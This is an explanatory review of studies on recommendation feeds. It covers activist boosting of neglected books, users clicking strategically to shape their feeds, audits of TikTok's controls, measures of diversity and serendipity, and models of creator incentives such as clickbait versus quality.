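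### A test with young-adult books

Fedorova and colleagues then tried boosting on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record the books they have read or want to read. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users. The model had to use a reader's history to pick which two of four young-adult books from 2015 the reader had added to their shelf.

For 21,310 other readers, the model got at least one of the two right 98.8 per cent of the time, but random picks would do so 83 per cent of the time. The model relied heavily on popularity, and it was usually wrong for readers of little-known books when the alternatives were by popular authors.

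The researchers chose ten such neglected authors and simulated a campaign by altering the training data. They selected 80 per cent of the users whose 2015 books included one of the 30 most popular. In the altered data, each of these users added a 2015 book by one of the ten authors to their shelf and interacted with older books by one, three or seven of them. The researchers then trained a new model on each version of the data.

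Before the campaign, the model recommended the neglected book in 47 of the 149 cases in which a test reader had actually shelved it. After the lightest version of the campaign, it recommended the book in 145. For the novelist Allan Stratton, the figure rose from 2 of 21 readers to all 21. Extra interactions with older books brought no further gain. The model's overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 per cent.

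This is good evidence that boosting can work when the model's assumptions don't hold, since the tastes of Goodreads readers overlap and the recommender was a language model. But a campaign that recruits 80 per cent of mainstream readers is far larger than activists are likely to organise. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to succeed too, but did not test this because retraining the models took a lot of computation.

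The small loss of accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems that mainstream readers were unharmed. The two wrong answers in each accuracy question were random 2015 books, so they would rarely have included a boosted book. The altered data may well have led the model to recommend the ten authors to readers of popular books, as in the example with three boosters, but the test would seldom have detected this.

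### Why the platform may gain from a protest

Fedorova and colleagues show that people who boost neglected posts may be helping the platform, though many of them see themselves as resisting it. This may be so whether the company wants accurate recommendations or as much engagement as possible. In the four-reader example, Tom's boost means that all four readers get their favourite, up from three, and the total of all ratings, which stands for engagement, rises from 4 to 4.9. A company that sells advertising beside its content can profit from that extra activity.

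Boosting raises engagement almost by definition, because it means adding ratings, whether or not the boost does any good. If all three mainstream readers boost the niche book, engagement rises to 6.7 while only one reader gets the right book. A company that cared only about engagement would prefer that outcome. The model leaves out the time boosters spend on posts they don't enjoy, and it leaves out advertisers. An advertiser who paid for Tom's 0.9 would be buying the attention of someone who doesn't like the book, much as advertisers do in a general pod.

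## Viewers who change what they click to shape their own feeds

Tom's insincere rating got Sam a better recommendation, but people more often try to influence their own feeds. Of the 100 people Fedorova and colleagues surveyed, 68 had deliberately interacted with something to see more like it and 62 had avoided interacting with something to see less like it, while 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds.

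Strategic engagement, a form of gaming in the broad sense, means liking, watching or skipping something partly to influence later recommendations.

### Naive and strategic viewers

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes this behaviour with a simple model. A platform recommends T items to a user, one after another. The user responds to each item Z with a behaviour B, such as watching for 50 seconds and tapping "like", and gets a payoff U(Z, B). A naive user considers only the item on the screen, while a strategic user also considers the recommendations that will follow.

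naive user: choose the behaviour with the highest U(Z, B) now

strategic user: choose the policy with the highest expected total of U(Z, B) over all T items

A policy is a rule for responding to whatever comes up. The expected total depends on how the user believes the software turns past behaviour into new recommendations. How the software really works affects what the user gets, but not what the user chooses.

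Cen and colleagues illustrate this with a cat video. A viewer would enjoy watching it, but she believes that showing any interest will bring her nothing but cat videos, and she prefers many other things. Suppose she will see ten videos in all, a cat video is worth 2 to her, and other videos are worth 3 on average (the numbers are invented). The table shows her expected total for each response.

| Response to the cat video | If she believes watching counts | If she believes only likes count |
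|---|---|---|
| Watch and like | 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 | 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 |
| Watch without liking | 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 | 2 + 9 × 3 = 29 |
| Skip | 0 + 9 × 3 = 27 | 0 + 9 × 3 = 27 |

A naive viewer watches the video whatever she believes, because watching is worth 2 to her and skipping is worth 0. A strategic viewer skips it if she thinks watching counts, and watches without liking it if she thinks only likes count. Her taste for cats is the same in both cases, but the records she leaves are different. A wrong belief can leave her worse off, since if she watches without liking and the software counts watching, she ends up with 20 instead of 27.

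The better choice also depends on how many videos are left. If only one more video will follow, watching is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and skipping is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so even a strategic viewer watches.

The model assigns each video a separate value, so it doesn't account for people who want variety. Someone who enjoys one cat video a day but would hate nine in a row has even more reason to skip the first.

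### An experiment with a music player

A platform can't easily tell strategic users from naive ones, because it records what people click but not why. To distinguish them, Cen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the algorithm while keeping the recommendations the same. According to the model, a naive user shouldn't respond to a change in those beliefs or to the prospect of future recommendations.

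They built a music player resembling Spotify, with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people online. After they excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually, 657 remained. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The software picked songs at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres, so nothing participants did affected which songs came next.

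The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and then recommend music for them to assess. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. In the first session, they asked everyone to behave as they would on their usual music service. Before the second, a third learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no new information.

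In the second session, participants who had been told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told about listening time rated 6.4. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9. People who got no new information fell in between, which suggests that they already assumed likes had some effect.

The descriptions had less effect on listening time, and the average hardly changed. People who had heard that listening time counted may have varied it more, staying longer on some songs and leaving others sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

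The promise of recommendations had a broader effect. People who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were going through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, even though this left less time to enjoy the ones they liked.

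### Were participants just being helpful?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, so a participant told that likes matter might take this as a hint to use the like button. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results.

Each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. People who were promised recommendations used every button more, although the promise didn't mention any. People who were told only about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, which their instructions never mentioned. People under 35 responded to the promise mainly by skipping faster, while older people, who read the same words, mainly rated and clicked more.

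The difference between age groups is the weakest of these arguments, because younger and older people might also differ in how they try to please the researchers. The drop in likes is not conclusive either, because someone who treats "listening time counts" as an instruction would probably stop using the like button.

The model also predicts that knowing how an algorithm learns should matter mostly to people who expect recommendations from it. But the researchers found no significant evidence that the descriptions had a larger effect on people who expected recommendations than on those who didn't. Cen and colleagues suggest that habits from services like Spotify might explain this, but a tendency to follow hints might also explain it.

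The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic engagement than the larger effect of the descriptions. Participants who used music services more than once a week, and so had more to gain, rated 4.7 more songs if they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more for everyone else. Because the songs were random, the experiment can't show whether this effort would have brought people better music.

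### How common it is

After the experiment, participants answered an open question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate runs. On average, it classified 47 per cent as clearly strategic, 28 per cent as not strategic and 25 per cent as unclear. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the strategic group, so the 47 per cent figure is a rough estimate.

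Other surveys found somewhat more of this behaviour. Besides the 68 and 62 people in the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 53 per cent of 234 TikTok users surveyed in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used likes or dislikes to steer later recommendations. The questions differed, and all the respondents take paid surveys online, so they may know more about algorithms than most users do. Still, strategic engagement is not limited to a few enthusiasts.

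Participants described their tactics in answers to the open question. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated by the rock band Blink-182 because they liked the band, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another leaves a playlist of one genre running for a day or two to get more of that genre. Some avoid liking a song they enjoy because they like only one type of song by that artist. Others look things up in a private browser window or keep several accounts.

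These habits can mislead a company that is testing a new ranking. If likes go up, the company would normally conclude that people prefer the new posts, but they may enjoy those posts less and be tapping "like" more often to get different ones.

### Videos that keep coming back

People have reason to take such care over what they click if a feed's direction is easy to change by accident and hard to change back. For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023 about videos they could not get rid of. They recruited people who could describe something they were trying to avoid, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is.

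Many participants blamed a small event for what appeared in their feeds. One said that after a single search, TikTok had filled the feed with the subject for the next five weeks. Another had lent his phone to a friend who looked up a health problem, and had seen videos about antibiotics ever since. Because TikTok videos loop, some participants suspected that they had put the phone down while a video was playing and the software had counted the repeats as interest. Others blamed the people they followed, including one who started getting car videos after looking at her partner's page.

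| Tactic for removing unwanted videos | Participants (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Scrolling away quickly | 9 |
| Engaging more with videos they did want | 4 |
| Using the "Not Interested" button | 2 |
| Filtering out keywords | 2 |
| Blocking accounts | 2 |

The more laborious tactics often failed because videos on one subject can use many different words and come from many accounts. A participant with no interest in weddings blocked "marriage", "engaged", "bride" and several related words, but wedding videos that used other words still came through. Blocking accounts did little for someone who got each unwanted video from a different creator. A participant who couldn't escape videos about perfectly organised lives deleted her account.

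Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence", meaning that a feed seems not to respond however hard someone tries to change it. The interviews show that people experience feeds this way, but someone who sees three wedding videos in an evening can't know whether they would have seen ten without the filter.

### Testing TikTok's controls

Measuring how rejecting a subject affects a feed requires two accounts with the same viewing history, only one of which rejects the subject. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created such pairs by running TikTok's app on simulated phones, recording which videos an account had watched, and sending the same record to TikTok from new accounts. In a check with cooking videos, the new accounts were shown about as many of them as the original account.

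The researchers first set up accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its subject, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the subject and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting soon each made up 44.5 per cent of the feed in their accounts, and fitness made up 38 per cent. In accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5 per cent of the feed, and fitness and betting 1.5 per cent each.

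Next they tested ways of signalling a loss of interest, starting with cooking. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching them, 16 per cent for copies that skipped them within two seconds, and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked each one "Not Interested". Skipping roughly halved the number of cooking videos, and the button reduced it to about the level of an account that had never shown an interest in cooking.

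The researchers then ran five trials for each subject. In the last stage, some accounts that had been rejecting the subject began watching it again. The researchers recorded a "relapse" if such an account got significantly more videos on the subject than its twin, which was still rejecting them.

| Subject | "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
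|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault in the software, since a person who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them. A relapse is more worrying for someone who is trying to give up betting and watches a few videos about it in a weak moment, although betting was the subject that came back least often.

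These results don't necessarily conflict with the interviews. Nine of the 14 interviewees relied on scrolling away, which in the cooking test still left about one video in six on the unwanted subject. Only two used the button that worked best, which TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press, where users may never find it. The automated accounts also had no other interests and rejected every video on the subject, through 200 videos at a stretch. Few people are so consistent, and Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. TikTok may also have changed its software in the years between the interviews and the paper.

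The cooking test also suggests why the button can disappoint people who use it regularly. It seems to undo the feed's personal tilt towards a subject without banning the subject, and some subjects are common in everybody's feed. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026), a study of comments by users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, quotes a person who clicked "not interested" every day and still got World Cup posts every day. Another had no interest in football, marked the posts as unwanted many times, and finally started blocking accounts. During a World Cup, a feed with no personal tilt would probably still contain plenty of football. But Xiaohongshu's button may also be weaker than TikTok's, and the comments don't show which explanation is right.

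### What friends send

Choosing what to click to shape a feed becomes awkward when the post comes from a friend. Song, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm*, interviewed 21 young adults in South Korea who regularly exchange memes in private messages on Instagram. Most of these memes carry little news, and people send them to show that they are thinking of each other. Participants in the 2015 study felt similarly about tags.

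Many of the interviewees believed that if they opened a meme from a friend, watched it to the end, saved it or liked it, Instagram would take this as evidence of their own taste and show them more like it. Sometimes they welcomed this. One had recently become fond of goats and couldn't get the feed to show any until a friend began sending goat videos. But when the memes were frightening, distasteful or just not funny to them, they felt that a friend's taste was affecting their own feed, which Song and colleagues call "algorithmic contagion". One participant suspected a friend of deliberately passing on unpleasant content so as not to be the only one who had to see it.

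On this theory, opening a friend's message can affect the recipient's feed in unwanted ways that the friend doesn't see. The recipient can't easily refuse, because blocking the friend or leaving the conversation would hurt the friendship. Pressing "Not Interested" afterwards doesn't hurt the friendship, but participants couldn't tell whether it worked. One had blocked a long list of meme accounts and said that new ones appeared after they watched "just a few" memes.

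Eighteen of the 21 participants put up with the result, either using "Not Interested" on particular posts only or scrolling past, and very few kept separate accounts. So the study explains why people might hesitate to open what friends send, but not how many do. The clearest cases of avoidance come from the survey by Cen and colleagues. One respondent had many YouTube accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect their recommendations, and another worried whenever a friend with different taste in music wanted to search for something on the respondent's phone.

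Song and colleagues studied beliefs and did not test whether opening a message changes anyone's Instagram feed. Their screening questions asked people whether they thought it did, which may have given some participants the idea.

### The price of trying something new

If one click brings many similar posts, a person who opens something unfamiliar risks more than a dull minute. Suppose an ordinary post in a woman's feed is worth 3 to her, and a friend sends a clip about a subject she has never tried. There is a one in four chance that she will enjoy the subject, in which case every post about it is worth 5. Otherwise, such posts are worth nothing to her. (These numbers are invented too.)

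The clip is worth 1.25 to her on average, 1.75 less than an ordinary post. If she enjoys it, ten of her next posts will be about the subject, for a gain of 10 × 2 = 20. She has a one in four chance of enjoying it, so this adds 5 on average. If she dislikes it, each further post on the subject replaces an ordinary one and loses her 3. The chance of disliking it is three in four, so the average loss per further post is 2.25.

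| Unwanted posts that follow if she dislikes the clip | Average gain from opening it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −1.25 |
| 10 | −19.25 |

She should open the clip if she can get rid of the subject after one unwanted post, but not if it takes two. A familiar subject is much less risky. If she had a three in four chance of enjoying it, opening the clip would gain her 8.25 on average, even if a bad choice led to ten unwanted posts. Fear of unwanted posts therefore discourages people mainly from trying the subjects they know least about.

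As with the cat video, her choice depends on what she thinks will follow, and she may be wrong. None of these studies measured the effect of a single click. The TikTok accounts that got feeds full of cooking had watched 25 videos from a search and then every cooking video they came across, which is a much stronger signal than one click. The five weeks of videos after one search were recalled by one person. If people overestimate the effect of a click, they are needlessly passing up things they might have enjoyed.

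People who look at unfamiliar things in a private window or a second account avoid this problem, but their main feed doesn't reflect the new interest. Collaborative filtering can't use that interest either, so people with similar records are less likely to be offered the same thing.

Some viewers use strategic engagement to get more variety. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommendation software, found four reasons for trying to customise a feed: more diverse content, more relevant posts, fewer inappropriate ones and privacy. Participants also complained that the software learned their tastes well at first but was slow to adjust when these changed.

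One person in the survey by Cen and colleagues went further, liking YouTube videos they disliked, disliking ones they enjoyed, subscribing to dozens of channels and leaving the room while videos played. They wanted to be "purposefully unpredictable" and get "lots of new stuff". They didn't need the feed to show them the videos they really wanted, because those were in their list of subscriptions.

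## What unwanted, serendipitous and diverse content mean, and how they are measured

The claim from the 2015 tagging study covers unwanted posts, surprises and variety, and a feed can gain any one of these without the others. For example, the person who confused YouTube on purpose wanted new videos, but a new video can be enjoyable or a waste of time, and twenty new videos on one subject don't make a varied feed.

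### Surprises people like and surprises they don't

Unwanted content means posts a viewer would rather not have seen. Serendipitous content is both unexpected and welcome to the viewer. Both depend on the viewer, so the same poem can be serendipitous for one dance fan and unwanted for another.

For *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium about what they had discovered through recommendations on services such as Spotify, Netflix and Instagram. The interviews include an example for each cell of this table.

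| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | LinkedIn posts about a man's own field, which he found interesting but wouldn't have missed | A flood of depressing posts after a man had liked a few while he was sad |
| Unexpected | Serendipity: a Netflix documentary about twins that led a fantasy fan to become a vegetarian | Other odd suggestions at the top of the same woman's Netflix screen, some of them "really bad" |

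Both examples in the bottom row come from the same woman and the same part of the same screen. If Netflix had offered her only fantasy series, she would have avoided the bad suggestions but missed the documentary.

To keep only the welcome surprises, software would have to predict which ones a viewer will enjoy, and her past activity is least useful for subjects she has never tried. Suppose 20 of the posts competing for places in her feed are about subjects new to her, and she would enjoy four of them. If the software can't tell the 20 apart, its best estimate is that she has a 20 per cent chance of enjoying each. All 20 then rank below familiar posts that she has a 50 per cent chance of enjoying, so the feed loses 16 unwanted posts and four serendipitous ones.

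Predictable unwanted posts don't pose this problem. Instagram could have shown the sad man fewer depressing posts without costing him any surprises.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) offers some evidence of the trade-off. It compared feeds based on an interview about what a person wanted to see with feeds based on a description the person wrote alone. The interview-based feeds had more posts that participants wanted and fewer that they disliked, but several participants found them too narrow.

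Binst and colleagues define serendipity more broadly than the table does. They require the encounter to be unintentional and to feel fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. It can feel fortuitous because the content was hard to find, and refreshing because it revives an old interest. One man's discovery of a new wave band from Belarus therefore counts, although the music suited his existing taste. By this definition, a feed can produce serendipity without showing more varied content.

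### Two hard cases

People sometimes come to appreciate posts that annoyed them at first. One of the Belgian interviewees bought a pair of moccasins that an online shop had recommended, mainly because they were on sale. He would never have chosen the style himself, but he came to like it. Tagged posts that a participant in the 2015 study called spam had introduced him to people he wanted to work with.

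Whether such a post is unwanted depends on when someone asks. Suppose a dance fan taps "not interested" on a poem in March and buys the poet's book in June. A survey would count the poem as unwanted in March and as serendipitous in June. Platforms mostly record the first reaction, but it makes sense to record both, because the later pleasure doesn't undo the earlier annoyance.

A feed can also be varied in topic but uniform in viewpoint. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 automated TikTok accounts. Some searched for videos from one side of US politics, then watched more of the same and any cooking videos they came across. About a quarter of their feed was cooking and a larger share was politics, but the political videos came overwhelmingly from the side each account had first searched for.

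One-sided feeds don't necessarily change people's opinions. The University of Pennsylvania described four experiments in which about 9,000 people got either balanced video recommendations or ones that matched the politics of the last video they had watched. The type of recommendation had little effect on their political beliefs.

### Whose variety?

Exposure diversity is the variety of content that one person sees, and supply diversity is the variety that people post. When the woman in the 2015 study tagged dance followers in a poem, she could increase their exposure diversity, but she would have added the same poem to the supply without the tags. Supply limits exposure, since no ranking can show poems that nobody posts. But a large supply of poems doesn't add variety to dance fans' feeds if the software shows the poems only to poetry readers.

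The variety each person sees can also rise while the variety across a population falls. Suppose four people see 20 posts each, one only about bread, one only about clocks, one only about dance and one only about poetry. The ranking then changes, and all four see ten posts about bread and ten about clocks. Each person now sees two topics instead of one, but the four feeds have become alike. The group as a whole sees two topics instead of four, even if people still post about dance and poetry.

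Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, place every item on a line of genres and measure the two kinds of variety separately. Intra-user diversity is the variance of the genres that one person consumes, averaged over everyone. Inter-user diversity is the variance of people's average genres. The ratio of the two measures the strength of the filter bubble, in which people with different tastes have little in common.

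filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity ÷ intra-user diversity

For example, suppose one person consumes items at points 1 and 3 on the line and another consumes items at 7 and 9. Their averages are 2 and 8, which have a variance of 9, and each person's own variance is 1, so the effect is 9. If both switch to items at 3 and 7, the variance between them falls to 0 and each person's own variance rises to 4. The effect is then 0, meaning the bubble has gone, but the two people now consume the same things.

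In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on past behaviour weakened filter bubbles mainly by steering everyone towards the most popular items. The variety of items each person consumed hardly changed.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. They tested eight recommendation algorithms and changed how often simulated users followed the recommendations, from never to always. The paradox is that following recommendations more often can make each person's choices more varied while making everyone's choices together less varied.

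In the music simulations, the more often people followed recommendations, the more evenly they spread their listening. In the shopping simulations, this effect was weak, but sales became concentrated on fewer products. With three of the algorithms, shoppers' purchases were more than twice as similar to each other when people always followed the recommendations as when they never did.

Individual variety also fell over the two simulated years, so Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gains illusory. But they report this fall at every level of reliance on recommendations, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. Part of the fall may come from how the model represents people choosing for themselves. Shopping baskets are also an imperfect guide to social media feeds.

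### A measure of variety

Researchers often measure the variety of a feed with Shannon entropy, a formula from information theory. They first sort the posts into topics and work out each topic's share of the feed, p.

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The result is in bits, and it is 0 if every post is about the same topic. It rises as the feed covers more topics and covers them more evenly. A feed of 19 dance posts and one poetry post has topic shares of 0.95 and 0.05.

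H = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29 bits

A feed of 20 posts with ten about dance, five about poetry and five about cooking has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

The most that three topics can score is 1.58 bits, when each takes up a third of the feed.

*Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (2026) calculates the entropy of the topics that each user retweeted and averages it over all users. It also measures how unequal this variety is across users, because the average doesn't show whether a few people have very broad interests while many have narrow ones. Variety became more evenly distributed until 2017, but became more unequal again in 2018. Retweets show what people chose to pass on, which may be much narrower than what they saw.

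Entropy depends heavily on how the researcher divides posts into topics. Splitting the 19 dance posts into ten about ballet and nine about hip-hop raises the same feed's entropy from 0.29 to 1.23 bits. Entropy also ignores how different the topics are. A feed with ten posts about tango and ten about waltz scores 1 bit, the same as a feed with ten about tango and ten about astronomy.

A high score doesn't mean that the viewer likes the posts, since a feed split 10/5/5 among three subjects the viewer hates still scores 1.5 bits. The score also depends on what the researcher classifies. A feed of ten cooking posts and ten posts supporting one political party scores 1 bit for topic, but its political posts score 0 for viewpoint.

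### Counting surprises and annoyances

Entropy can be calculated from a list of posts alone, but unwanted content and serendipity depend on what the viewer thinks of the posts, and the most direct way to find out is to ask. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) tested an assistant that comments on a person's feed and offers options such as seeing something completely new. In a laboratory study of 28 people, participants rated the assistant 5.72 for serendipity on average, compared with 4.31 for a chat program that waited for them to speak first.

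Ratings like these may be too high. Binst and colleagues require a serendipitous encounter to be unintentional, but someone who has just asked for a surprise is looking out for one. Viewers can also rate only the posts they saw, so a survey can't measure the serendipity that a ranking removed.

Surveys about past experiences depend on memory, and many of the Belgian interviewees struggled to recall a recommendation that had improved their lives. Surveys of current users also leave out people who quit because of unwanted posts, as one of the interviewees did with X.

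Many studies calculate serendipity from records instead of asking people, for instance by scoring how unpopular a post is or how little it resembles what the person usually sees. Binst and colleagues object that such scores measure an opportunity for serendipity, which the person may not experience. They also object to adding up scores for the separate components. With invented scores out of 5, a random post of no value to the viewer could rate 5 for fortuitous, 5 for refreshing and 1 for enriching. Its total of 11 would beat the 9 of a post that rates 3 on each. They suggest requiring a minimum score on every component.

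Platforms can measure unwanted content by counting how often people hide posts or tap "not interested". These counts come from ordinary use, cover huge numbers of people and don't depend on memory. But they miss most annoyed people, who never press anything. Xie and Qi interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin. All 12 had noticed their feeds becoming repetitive, but only three marked posts as "not interested", while eight kept scrolling and hoped for something better.

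The number of presses also depends on the app's design. If TikTok moved its hard-to-find button somewhere obvious, presses would probably rise even if the videos stayed the same.

A press also doesn't show why the person pressed the button. They may have found the post offensive, or seen five like it that day. They may even have enjoyed it and pressed the button to avoid getting more, as a strategic viewer might with a cat video. The 2015 claim depends on whether people are rejecting surprises or repetition, and the count combines the two.

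### Automated accounts on TikTok

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) avoided having to guess what viewers wanted by using 42 automated accounts, or bots, with fixed interests. They ran the bots between June and August 2024. Some looked for gaming videos, some for food videos and some for both.

A language model classified each video as matching the bot's interests or not, based on the video's description and hashtags. If it matched, the bot liked the video, watched it again and followed its creator. Otherwise the bot watched 5 to 10 per cent of the video and moved on. Most bots got through about 3,000 videos in a week.

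| Bot's interest | Videos before matching content surged (average) | Matching share of all videos | Correlation between matching share and hashtag variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% | −0.92 |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% | −0.80 |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% | −0.71 |

For most bots, the surge came within the first 200 videos, which Baumann and colleagues equate to about an hour and a half of viewing. TikTok removed the bots with no interests, so the researchers had no neutral feed for comparison. Instead, they compared the share of videos matching a bot's interest with the share in its feed before the surge and in the feeds of bots with the other interest. It was well above both.

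Even in the gaming feeds, about a third of the videos were about something else. The bots with two interests got 49 per cent gaming videos and 18 per cent food videos, although they responded to both in the same way.

Baumann and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different hashtags a bot had seen by the total number it had seen, counting repeats. This ratio fell gradually during the week, but it would also fall in a feed that never changed, because repeats accumulate. If a feed drew hashtags at random from a fixed list of 100, the ratio would be about 0.96 after ten hashtags and 0.10 after a thousand. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that discovery normally slows in this way. The abstract of the journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), no longer mentions a gradual decline over time.

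The correlations in the table are better evidence because they compare bots with each other at the end of their runs. For the gaming bots, the correlation was close to −1, the value at which hashtag variety falls in exact proportion as the matching share rises. The bots whose interests TikTok amplified most therefore tended to see the least varied hashtags.

However, gaming videos tend to share hashtags, so a feed with more gaming videos will usually have fewer different hashtags. The correlation may therefore largely reflect the increase in gaming videos. It doesn't show that the remaining third of the feed became less varied.

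As the share of matching videos rose, the average number of likes per video fell, so the bots were moving away from the popular videos that everybody sees. Their feeds became narrower but not more alike across users, which in Anwar and colleagues' terms looks more like a filter bubble than homogenisation.

### Evidence of less narrowing

*PersonaAct* (2026) also found that recommendations narrowed on the Chinese video platform Bilibili. After 800 interactions, their variety had fallen by 20 per cent for simulated users with one personality and by 40 per cent for those with another. But other recent work suggests that feeds narrow less, or only for short periods.

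*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of the platform and concluded that its recommendations had become significantly more diverse over three years. It also found that the results of such tests go out of date quickly, which applies to the results of the 2024 bot tests as well.

Pecher and colleagues found that TikTok amplified some interests and let others fade. For each of four contested topics, eight accounts searched for videos on it and watched 25 of them. Over the next 15 days, the US politics accounts got 5,117 political videos in total, while the flat-earth accounts got 735 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate change accounts six.

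This is evidence against the idea that TikTok traps people in whatever they first watch, but it doesn't show that TikTok gave these accounts more variety. The accounts also watched cooking videos whenever they came across them, and cooking gradually took over the feeds that had started with flat-earth, vaccination or climate videos. Those feeds were still narrow, but about a different topic.

The strongest evidence of variety comes from data on real people. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, analysed viewing histories donated by TikTok users, which contained 2.65 million videos. They used an AI model to group the videos by pictures and sound, because hashtags can be missing or misleading (#reddye can refer to hair dye or food colouring).

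On any given day, people spent much of their time on a few topics, but those topics changed frequently. Recommendations also became more individual over time and did not converge on trending videos. The donors were volunteers, many from one university campus, so other users' feeds might differ.

These findings are compatible with the bot results, because a bot programmed to seek only gaming videos for a week shows TikTok no change in interest, whereas people get bored, take up hobbies and drop them. The period a researcher measures also affects the result. If someone's feed shows ten bread videos on Monday and ten clock videos on Tuesday, its entropy is 0 on each day and 1 bit over the two days together.

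## How the pursuit of reach changes what gets posted

People who want reach choose their subjects, headlines and formats partly by what they think the software favours, so a change in the ranking can alter the variety of what gets posted as well as the order of existing posts. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) reports that after a Facebook update in 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that the feed was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland, the same update led to more negative political messages.

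It is hard to tell from such cases whether people posted differently or the feed just showed different posts. Much of the research on this question therefore uses mathematical models, which can separate the two.

### Quality and tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can raise engagement by improving quality, for example by checking facts, or by adding tricks, such as a sensational headline. In the model, viewers like quality and a trick always makes the post worse for them, so the baker's honest line about the oven fire would count as quality.

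In the simplest version, q is the amount of quality in a post and g is the amount of tricks.

engagement = q + g

viewer's benefit = q − g ÷ t + a

creator's cost = q + c × g

The viewer's tolerance for tricks is t, and the benefit of a plain post that took no effort is a. The effort that tricks take, c, is between 0 and 1, so tricks always take less effort than quality. Being shown to the viewer is worth 1 to a creator, whose payoff is the chance of being shown minus the effort the post took.

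The software shows the viewer the post with the most engagement, leaving out any post whose benefit to the viewer is below 0, because the viewer would ignore it. A creator who keeps adding tricks therefore eventually has to add quality to keep the viewer.

### Two bakers and one viewer

Suppose two bakers compete for one viewer, tricks take no effort (c = 0), and t and a are both 1. The viewer's benefit is then q − g + 1, and a post takes its baker q units of effort.

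If both bakers publish posts with no quality or tricks, each is shown half the time and earns 0.5, and the viewer gets a benefit of 1. But either baker can be shown every time by adding tricks of 0.1, which take no effort. The other responds with 0.2, and they keep going until both reach 1 and the viewer's benefit falls to 0.

Any more tricks would drive the viewer away unless the baker also adds quality. A post with quality 0.1 and tricks 1.1 keeps the viewer's benefit at 0, and its engagement of 1.2 beats the rival's 1. The baker gives up 0.1 to gain a view worth 1, so the rival now has reason to raise quality to 0.2 and tricks to 1.2.

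This race can't go beyond a quality of 1, where making the post takes as much effort as the view is worth. No fixed choice of quality is stable, even at that limit. If both bakers post at a quality of 1, each puts in 1 unit of effort for a 50% chance of being shown and loses 0.5 on average, so either would do better to drop back to 0.

In the stable outcome, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, each baker varies her posts unpredictably. She is equally likely to choose any level of quality from 0 to 1, and she always sets the level of tricks 1 higher than quality. Against a rival who does this, a post with quality 0.3 wins 30 per cent of the time and costs 0.3, so it earns 0 on average. Every other quality level from 0 to 1 also earns 0 on average, so neither baker can gain by changing her plan.

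The table compares this outcome with what happens if the software ranks by quality or picks posts at random. When it ranks by quality, the bakers end up in the same race but don't use the tricks. They have no reason to publish anything but plain posts if the picks are random.

| How the software picks | Average quality seen | Average tricks seen | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
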